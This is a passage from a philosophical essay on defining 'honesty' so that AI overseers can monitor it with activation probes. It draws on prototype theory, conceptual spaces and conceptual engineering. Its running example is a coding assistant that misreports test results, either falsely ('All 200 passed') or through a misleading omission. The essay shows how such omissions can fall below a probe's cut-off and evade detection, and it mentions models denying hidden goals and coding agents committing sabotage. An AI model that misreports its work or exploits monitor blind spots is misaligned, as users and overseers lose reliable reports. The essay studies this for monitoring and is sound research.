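For example, let the first number in an activation measure how strongly a reply contradicts the model's beliefs, and the second how far it would mislead the user. Suppose honest replies average (0, 0) and the lies in the training data average (4, 2). The direction is then (4, 2), and the cut-off is (16 + 4) / 2 = 10. "All 200 passed", at (4, 2), scores 20 and counts as a lie. "I ran the tests and 180 passed" doesn't contradict the model's beliefs but is very misleading, so we might put it at (0, 3). It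 scores 6, below the cut-off, so the probe classifies it as honest. It is closer to the honest average (3 units away) than to the average lie (about 4.1 units away).

A direction built from typical lies can therefore miss atypical ones, even if the model clearly represents what makes them misleading. Generators that write stories about lying are likely to produce many flat denials and few careful omissions. If omissions make up 5 per cent of the lies, the average moves only to (3.8, 2.05), and the omission scores about 6.2 against a cut-off of about 9.3, so the probe still misses it. If they make up half, the average is (2, 2.5), and the omission scores 7.5 against a cut-off of about 5.1, so the probe catches it. But the probe then also flags a short, innocent reply at (0, 2.2), which scores 5.5.

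The overseer could instead keep the original direction and lower the cut-off to 5 to catch the omission. This would work if few honest replies score that high. An AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, so anyone who tests a probe on unusual lies should also report how many it catches at the cut-off in use.

According to exemplar theory, a rival to prototype theory, people compare a new case with particular cases they remember. A detector could likewise compare each activation with its nearest neighbours in the training data instead of with an average. A handful of similar omissions might then be enough to catch this one, but a few mislabelled examples could do much more harm than they would if the detector used an average.

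The probe sorts replies by their distance from two prototypes, the average lie and the average honest reply. Its score measures how much closer an activation is to the first than to the second, which is different from how typical a lie it is. An activation at (8, 4) scores 40, twice as much as the average lie, although it is about 4.5 units away from that average. The score keeps rising as activations move further past the average lie in the same direction, so the replies with the highest scores may be extreme or strange rather than typical. The score also depends on which opposite the overseer chose.

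### When the prototype is a region

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed the geometry of prototypes in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). A conceptual space has a dimension for each relevant quality, such as hue and brightness for colours, and two things are close together if we find them similar. If each point belongs to its nearest prototype, the space divides into regions with straight boundaries, a division known as a Voronoi diagram. These regions are convex, meaning that anything between two members of a category also belongs to it. Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts are generally convex regions.

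The boundaries are too sharp for vague words, because only points exactly halfway between two prototypes are borderline cases. In *Vagueness: A Conceptual Spaces Approach* (2013), Igor Douven, Lieven Decock, Richard Dietz and Paul Égré replaced each prototype with a region of equally typical cases. We can pick one point from each region, draw the boundary between them, and repeat this for every possible choice. A case is borderline if it falls on one side of some of these boundaries and on the other side of others.

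Suppose the reply "practically all of them passed", given after 200 tests, is typically honest with 0 to 4 failures and typically dishonest with 30 to 50. If we choose one prototype from each range, the boundary lies halfway between them, so it can be as low as 15 (between 0 and 30) or as high as 27 (between 4 and 50). Whichever prototypes we choose, the reply is honest with fewer than 15 failures and dishonest with more than 27. In between, it is borderline. If all choices of prototypes are equally likely, 40 per cent of the boundaries fall below 20, so with 20 failures the reply is dishonest to degree 0.4.

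Each choice of prototypes gives one precisification of "honest", so this account fits well with supervaluationism. It also partly explains which precisifications are admissible, since we can ask people which cases they find typical. It doesn't settle whether role-play is lying, because people who disagree about that may still agree on the typical cases. The borderline zone also has suspiciously exact edges, at 15 and 27, because the account treats the typical regions as having exact edges.

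If activations behave like points in a conceptual space, probes built from different sets of clear lies and clearly honest replies should disagree on the replies that people also find hard to classify. Researchers could test this by computing a difference of means from each of many such sets and comparing how the resulting probes classify other replies. The sets would have to be large enough to keep estimation error small, and the researchers would need to check for irrelevant cues such as square brackets.

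However, activations may not have the kind of distances this account relies on. In a conceptual space, distance reflects how similar things seem to us, whereas the scale of the numbers in an activation can be arbitrary. If we triple the second number in every activation in the earlier example and adjust the model's later layers to compensate, the model will behave as before. But the average lie is now at (4, 6) and the omission at (0, 9). The omission is 9 units from the honest average and only 5 from the average lie, so the same method now classifies it as a lie. We therefore need a reason to choose one way of measuring distance before we can say which prototype is nearer. Linear discriminant analysis provides one, but the distances it implies need not match human judgments of similarity either.

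In some representations, lies would not form a convex region. For example, if a model represents only whether it knows an answer and whether it denies knowing it, the average lie coincides with the average honest reply. Comparing replies with prototypes would then work only if each kind of lie, denying knowledge the model has or claiming knowledge it lacks, had its own prototype.

### Typicality inside language models

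Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether more than 40 language models organize categories as people do. They digitized the ratings from Rosch's experiments and the 1978 study of borderline items, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. The researchers left out GPT-5 and Claude because they needed access to the models' internal states.

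They first grouped the items by their activations, without giving the grouping method the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with those categories, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an old and very small model, reached 0.60. All the models did better than chance, so their activations clearly contain a good deal of information about which items belong together.

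They then measured how similar each item's representation was to that of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the results with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that were best at separating categories were generally worse at ranking the items within them. A layer might therefore work well for detecting lies but poorly for estimating how typical or borderline a lie is.

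One weakness of the test is that the representation of the word "bird" may not be close to the average representation of birds, which prototype theory and the difference of means both use. Shani and colleagues also measured similarity with plain cosines, which can mislead here as they did for truth directions. The low correlations are good evidence that a simple comparison of words does not recover human typicality, but they don't show that the models lack information about it.

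Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do and lose meaning as a result. They scored each grouping of the items by adding together the information needed to specify an item's group and the spread within the groups. The models' groups scored better than the human categories. But the method that formed the models' groups minimizes that spread, which gave those groups an advantage. This conclusion therefore has less support than the finding that typicality correlations are weak.

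Models can also express degrees in their answers. Misra and Rayz tested a version of RoBERTa, another old model, that was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When a sentence described a living room at 70 degrees, with no unit, the model gave a probability of 0.93 that it was cool, 0.90 that it was warm and 0.71 that it was hot. Across many temperatures, its scores for "hot" were roughly the square of its scores for "warm", which is how an early theory of vague words defined "very warm". But unlike a person, the model leaned more towards "cold" than "hot" at 50 degrees Celsius, so a smooth range of scores doesn't show that a model's borderline cases are the same as ours.

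### Pet fish and odd numbers

In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith objected that prototypes combine badly. A guppy is not a typical pet or a typical fish, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. Suppose we rate it 0.3 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish. Under the usual rule for degrees of truth, its rating as a pet fish is the lower of the two, 0.3, when it should be something like 0.9.

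Averaging the two prototypes also fails, because the average of a dog and a trout is nothing like a guppy. Prototype theorists can reply that we form a new prototype for the combination using our knowledge of the world, such as the fact that people keep small, colourful fish in tanks. This is plausible, but it means that the two original prototypes do not determine the new one. Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee argued in 1995 that we should separate typicality from membership. A guppy is a pet fish because it is a pet and a fish, however typical it is of either.

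An overseer would face the same problem with a description such as "deception by omission in medical advice". Adding the directions for deception, omission and medical advice might produce one that responds to any incomplete medical text. It would be safer to collect examples of the whole combination and compute a new direction from them.

Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman reported in 1983 that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447. But "odd number" has an exact definition, and the same people agree that a number is either odd or not. Differences in typicality therefore can't show that a concept lacks a definition or has borderline cases.

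This objection applies only partly to Coleman and Kay, because they asked whether each speaker had lied, not how good an example of a lie the statement was. People who disagreed about Mary therefore disagreed about whether she had lied at all. But the objection applies fully to an overseer who reads a probe's score as a degree of dishonesty. An unusual lie may get a low score for the same reason that 447 gets a low rating, which is that it is unlike typical examples. "I do not know the answer" can be just as clear a lie as Moe's denial about the cake, even if hardly any of the lies in the training data look like it.

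## Conceptual engineering and changing the description

An overseer who can't tell which structure "honesty" stands for could change the word. Philosophers call the deliberate design of concepts conceptual engineering. In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, Chalmers (2020) divides the work into designing a concept, evaluating how well it serves its purpose, and getting people to use it. The work includes building new concepts as well as repairing old ones.

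### Carnap's method and Haslanger's question

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described the best-known method in 1950 and called it explication. We take an inexact concept, the explicandum, and replace it with a more exact one, the explicatum. Before we do so, we use examples to make clear which use of the word we care about. Alfred Tarski's explication of truth, for instance, covers "true sentence" but not "true friend". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives four criteria for a good replacement:

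- Similarity: it preserves the uses of the old concept that we care about.
- Exactness: it has clear rules, if possible within a precise theory.
- Fruitfulness: it helps us to state general laws or to connect the subject with established theories.
- Simplicity: it is no more complicated than the other three criteria require.

Carnap's four criteria are all matters of degree, and the similarity criterion allows large changes to a concept. For example, people used to count whales as fish, but biologists adopted a concept of fish that excluded whales because it was more useful. On Carnap's approach, an explicatum can be better or worse for a given purpose, but none is the correct one.

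Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, distinguishes three ways to answer a question such as "What is gender?" We can study our existing concept, look for the kind of thing that our words track, or ask what we want the concept for and define it accordingly. Haslanger takes the third approach, which she later called ameliorative. She wants concepts of gender and race that help to fight injustice, and holds that "the world by itself can't tell us what gender is". Coleman and Kay's research on "lie" took the first approach, and the search for reference magnets took the second. An overseer can try the third even if neither of those has produced a unique answer.

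### From "honest" to a testable definition

If the overseer wants to know when people shouldn't rely on what a coding assistant tells them, the relevant use of "honest" is the one in "honest reply". We can ignore its use in "honest face" and "honest day's work".

We might first define lying as a model saying something it doesn't believe is true. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) gives this as an example of a simple definition that language models can test, with one model inventing a counterexample and another revising the definition. One counterexample is a model that knows nothing about a treaty but confidently says the treaty dates from 1912. The model is bluffing, which most people would distinguish from lying. So we could change the definition to require that the model believes its statement is false.

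Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, adopt this requirement. To avoid philosophical uncertainty about deception, which usually involves intent, they try to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model asserts but believes to be false. They count a model as believing something if any of these conditions holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool's report that 20 tests failed.
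- The model says it once a minimal change to the prompt removes the pressure to say the opposite.
- The model did well in training on data that it could have predicted only by learning it.

The definition needs two changes before our overseer can use it. Taken literally, it can make an honest answer impossible. Suppose a tool reports that a treaty dates from 1921, but the model learned 1912 in training. The model then counts as believing both dates, so whichever one it gives counts as a knowing falsehood. We could settle such conflicts by asking the model for the date in the same conversation, while giving it no incentive to mislead.

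The other repair concerns whether role-play counts as asserting something. We could exclude only the lines a model produces in a role the user asked for, rather than all role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues put their personas in the system prompt, which a developer writes and a user may never see. A user who asks such a model about the Moon landing might take the answer at face value.

With both repairs, we call a reply "monitor-honest" if it asserts nothing that the model believes is false. The table compares this definition with ordinary usage.

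| Reply | Ordinary verdict | Monitor-honest? |
|---|---|---|
| "All 200 passed", after a tool lists 20 failures | Dishonest | No |
| A wrong date that the model learned in training | Honest | Yes |
| A date meant to mislead that happens to be right | Usually dishonest | No |
| "I do not know the answer", from a model that does | Dishonest, but the words don't reveal it | No, if the model answers once the pressure is gone |
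| A flat-earther's claim, in a role the user requested | Disputed | Yes |
| The same claim, in a role only the developer requested | Disputed | No |
| A confident guess | Disputed | Yes |
| "Practically all of them passed" | Borderline | Still borderline |
| "I ran the tests and 180 passed", to hide 20 failures | Misleading, and dishonest to many | Yes |

The definition settles three disputed cases and provides a test for the false denial of knowledge. It doesn't settle the exaggeration case, because we still don't know whether the model believes that "practically all" is false. Its worst result is in the last case, because a user who hears only about the 180 passes will probably rely on code that doesn't work.

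The definition is therefore only moderately similar to the ordinary word. It does better on exactness, at least when the conversation contains the evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues labelled 163,016 transcripts of this kind, then had another model check labels against a similar definition, and estimated that 0.74 per cent were wrong. We should expect more errors when someone has to remove a source of pressure from the prompt and judge whether the change was minimal.

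The definition's main strength is its fruitfulness. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes mostly on falsehoods that anyone could identify from the transcript, and the probes also detected some that nobody could identify that way. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, but the denial was true of one model and false of the other. A probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. Carnap hoped for concepts that let us generalize in this way, from examples that are easy to label to ones that are hard to label.

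The definition also gives the overseer a way to deal with the misleading omission. To detect sabotage by coding agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The overseer could likewise add "Did any tests fail?", so that the agent would have to make a false statement to hide the failures. This works only if the overseer thinks of the right question. The definition scores worst on simplicity because it has three conditions, a rule for conflicts and an exception, but Carnap gave that criterion the least weight.

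### Sharpening the old word

The overseer could drop the prefix and call these replies "honest". Chalmers observes that old words are already established and often have prestige, whereas getting people to use a new one is hard. The disadvantage of reusing an old word is that people also keep using it in its old sense.

Cappelen argues in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control* that we have hardly any power to change what a word means, because its meaning depends on its history, on how experts use it and on billions of conversations, and nobody knows exactly how these combine. Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023) describe several replies in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, one of which is that we often need only a local meaning. If a football pundit announces that "statistician" will mean a nerdy fan who never plays, the audience can follow the rest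 of the argument without any change to English.

That is enough for a team that labels training data, because everyone on the team can read the same instructions. But if the company advertises its model as "99 per cent honest", the public will not have read those instructions, so Cappelen's pessimism seems right about the advertisement.

### Splitting the word

Carnap found that scientists used "confirm" for two things. Evidence might make a hypothesis likely, or it might make it more likely than before. If P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis and P(H | E) its probability given the evidence, the two meanings are

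absolute confirmation: P(H | E) > threshold
incremental confirmation: P(H | E) > P(H)

If the threshold for absolute confirmation is 50 per cent, a test that raises the chance of a rare disease from 1 to 20 per cent confirms the diagnosis incrementally but not absolutely. Evidence that lowers a hypothesis's probability from 95 to 90 per cent confirms it absolutely but not incrementally. The philosopher Carl Hempel showed that some plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Distinguishing the two concepts removes the paradox, because some of the principles are true of one and some of the other.

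"Honesty" is a good candidate for the same treatment. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) distinguishes epistemic honesty (being open about the limits of one's knowledge) from interactive honesty, which includes not misleading users. An assistant could state its uncertainty accurately and still hide 20 failed tests. For monitoring, we could use separate terms for inaccuracy, knowing falsehood and misleading omission, and give each its own labels and probe. Chalmers, a pluralist about concepts, would also keep the word "honesty" for the purposes it still serves well.

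A distinction that is clear to us may not exist in the model. In one prompt, Natarajan and colleagues told a model to "tell a pleasant white lie to spare feelings"; in another, they told it to make things sound more impressive than they are. Few people would confuse these instructions, but a model might represent both kinds of deception in the same way. The overseer can keep both labels, since a user might forgive one kind and not the other, but shouldn't assume that the labels name two structures in the model.

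### Coining words for models

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that sharpening and splitting are not enough. They say people and machines divide up the world differently, so we need new words (neologisms) for human concepts we want to teach machines and for machine concepts we want to learn. Their example of a machine concept is whatever pattern led the Go program AlphaGo to play its surprising 37th move against Lee Sedol. They also recommend new words as protection against seeing what we hope to see. Researchers once found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of film reviews fairly well and called it the "sentiment neuron". A label such as "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would have reminded them that what the neuron tracked might differ from sentiment as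 we understand it.

The researchers teach a model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary. Every token has an embedding, the list of numbers that the model starts from when it reads the token. The researchers put the new token in prompts and adjust only its embedding until the model favours the responses they want over unwanted ones. When the word is absent, the model behaves exactly as before.

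Experiments tested this on Gemma, a small Google model. When asked for answers of a given length, up to 1,000 words, the unmodified model never complied on the test questions. When a trained neologism replaced the word "ensure" in the request, many more answers were long enough. Another experiment tested a neologism for diversity by having the model repeatedly guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten attempts about 69 per cent of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so it would succeed only about 20 per cent of the time even with 100 attempts. With the neologism, its guesses were much more varied.

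They also trained a word for Gemma's own idea of a good answer, using the answers it had rated highest and lowest. On average, Gemma rated responses to requests for "extremely" good answers in this sense 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The gap is modest, but the researchers had never trained the word with "not".

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. On average, the words closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual responses and the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma to describe the new words and used its descriptions in the prompts instead. These ordinary English descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap, which suggests that our existing vocabulary was nearly adequate. But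 people already had all seven concepts, so the result doesn't show that English could describe whatever AlphaGo had noticed.

Gemma listed "lack" among the synonyms of a word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Google's larger Gemini model also became much briefer. An English speaker wouldn't guess that "lack" means "brief". Similarly, when an overseer instructs a model about "honesty", the word may affect the model in ways it wouldn't affect a person.

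These neologisms change what a model does, but they don't measure what is happening inside it. Any embedding that produces the desired responses satisfies the training objective, and the success of "lack" shows that quite different inputs can have similar effects. A word for monitor-honest replies might make an assistant more honest, but it wouldn't locate the structure that the overseer wanted to watch.

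### Has the overseer changed the subject?

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication doesn't solve the original problem. He wrote that replacing the concept is "to change the subject". If a user asks whether the assistant was honest about the tests, and the developer replies that it was monitor-honest, the user can fairly complain that the developer answered a different question.

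Carnap answered that many philosophical problems arise only because ordinary language is confused, so nothing is lost when they disappear. That may be true of some puzzles about truth, but the user's question doesn't come from confused language, because they need to know whether the code works.

Cappelen answers that we can keep talking about the same topic while a word's meaning changes. On his view, a shared history connects the earlier and later uses of the word, and whether the topic is the same depends partly on the interests of the people interpreting the conversation. According to Koch and colleagues' summary of *The role of concepts in fixing language*, Sawyer agrees that people kept talking about fish after they stopped counting whales as fish, but doubts that Cappelen can explain this without concepts. Belleri (2021) points out that inquirers may face the problem whenever meanings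 change, even if nobody intended the change.

Haslanger's test is more practical, allowing a new definition to keep the old word if the word's central functions stay the same. Cappelen objects that we sometimes want to change a word's function too. This is a good objection to a general theory of topics, but our overseer has a fixed purpose, to know when to rely on a reply. By that standard, the definition stays on the subject when it flags "All 200 passed" and drifts from it when it accepts "I ran the tests and 180 passed".

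Chalmers would admit that the subject has changed. If we use a new term, we can say we are discussing a different and perhaps more important subject. *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond* (McPherson and Plunkett, 2021) treats continuity as one consideration among several, whose importance varies with the context. I think this is the best view for an overseer, because changing the subject does little harm in a laboratory's notes but a great deal if nobody tells the people who rely on the result.

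### Redefining honesty to fit the probe

In practice, Strawson's objection is most serious when the new definition makes someone's results look better. Suppose a test set has 100 dishonest replies, 60 of them knowing falsehoods and 40 misleading omissions. A probe catches 57 of the falsehoods and 4 of the omissions, or 61 per cent of the total. If the overseer then decides that omissions don't count as dishonest, the same probe catches 57 out of 60, or 95 per cent. If the overseer defines "dishonest" as "flagged by the probe", the probe catches every dishonest reply by definition.

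The last definition is exact and simple, and it may be fruitful if the score predicts other things. Of Carnap's criteria, only similarity counts against it. But if we adopted it, we could no longer use "honest" to ask whether the probe is any good. The philosopher Howard Stein made a related point about Carnap's method, that we have to compare proposed replacements in a language other than the ones they provide.

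The best protection is to write down the purpose, the definition and a set of labelled test cases before anyone trains a probe. People who are not building the probe should choose the cases, including some in which honesty does not coincide with obedience, likely wording or the other properties that have misled earlier probes. The definition must also let us label a reply without consulting the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues' conditions allow this, as does the default-belief definition if we record the default beliefs before further training can change them.

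Researchers can revise test cases without making the test circular. Von Klinski and colleagues used an automated system that rewrote questions and prompts until models reliably gave false answers in character. The system selected them based on the models' behaviour, not the probes' scores. Keeping the questions that a favoured probe got right would have made the test worthless.

Some later changes to the definition should be allowed, because we can learn something about honesty from a probe's failures, as biologists learned something about fish from whales. *The Counterexample Game* has useful rules for repairing definitions. Models may not switch to another concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions. Defining honesty as a low probe score breaks the rule against trivial definitions. We could add that anyone who changes the definition must give a reason that doesn't mention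 the probe's accuracy, relabel every case, test the probe on new ones, and report the results under both definitions. Readers could then compare 61 per cent with 95 per cent and judge what the change achieved.

### What a sharper description settles

Even a perfect definition of "honest" might not single out a structure. Williams and colleagues distinguish the content of a representation, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is the part of the network that does the representing. Sharpening "honest" specifies the content more exactly but not the vehicle, and one content can have several vehicles. XOR has an exact definition, yet researchers found 159 perfect mappings for it in one tiny network. The theorem on flexible mappings also applies to precisely defined algorithms.

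Defining a concept more precisely can still reduce the number of directions its description could refer to. Suppose "the model lied" has three readings, detecting and steering require different directions, and the directions differ in each of a model's 36 layers. "The honesty direction" could then refer to any of 3 × 2 × 36 = 216 directions. Choosing a reading leaves 72, but narrowing those to one requires choosing a layer and whether to detect or steer, which the meaning of "honest" doesn't determine.

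The overseer could also include those decisions in the description. "The difference of means at layer 20 for these 2,000 labelled replies" picks out exactly one direction. But it would do the same in a network with random weights, so this is no evidence that the model uses the direction or that the direction has anything to do with honesty. We still need interventions and tests on new cases to find that out.

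### Who may choose the definition?

Anyone is free to define "the difference of means at layer 20", but "honest" is a term of praise, and people who hear that a model is honest will trust it more. *Rigor in AI* (2025) warns that words borrowed from human life can suggest things about AI systems that nobody has shown.

Haslanger thinks that taking over an ordinary word requires a political justification as well as a semantic one. We have to consider whether the goals are acceptable, what intended and unintended effects the change will have, and whether the underlying values are justified. The definition of a word can also affect where attention and money go. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) applies conceptual engineering to the term "AI safety" and argues that the best conception covers social harms such as bias as well as catastrophes. A research group that accepted this conception would have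 reason to spend its budget differently.

A developer knows most about what its probes can measure, but also gains most from a lenient definition of "honest". Users suffer from the omissions such a definition allows, and they don't all mean the same thing by the word. Indonesian speakers who count an honest mistake as *bohong* might reasonably object to a standard based only on belief. A regulator or an independent standards body could consult these groups, although it would also need researchers to say which definitions are testable.

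I think developers should be free to choose technical terms for their own work, but shouldn't decide alone what their products must do to count as honest. Until someone with a better claim to decide does, a company could report the rate of knowing falsehoods and state that the figure excludes misleading omissions. This is less attractive than "99 per cent honest", but customers who read it will know to ask whether any tests failed.
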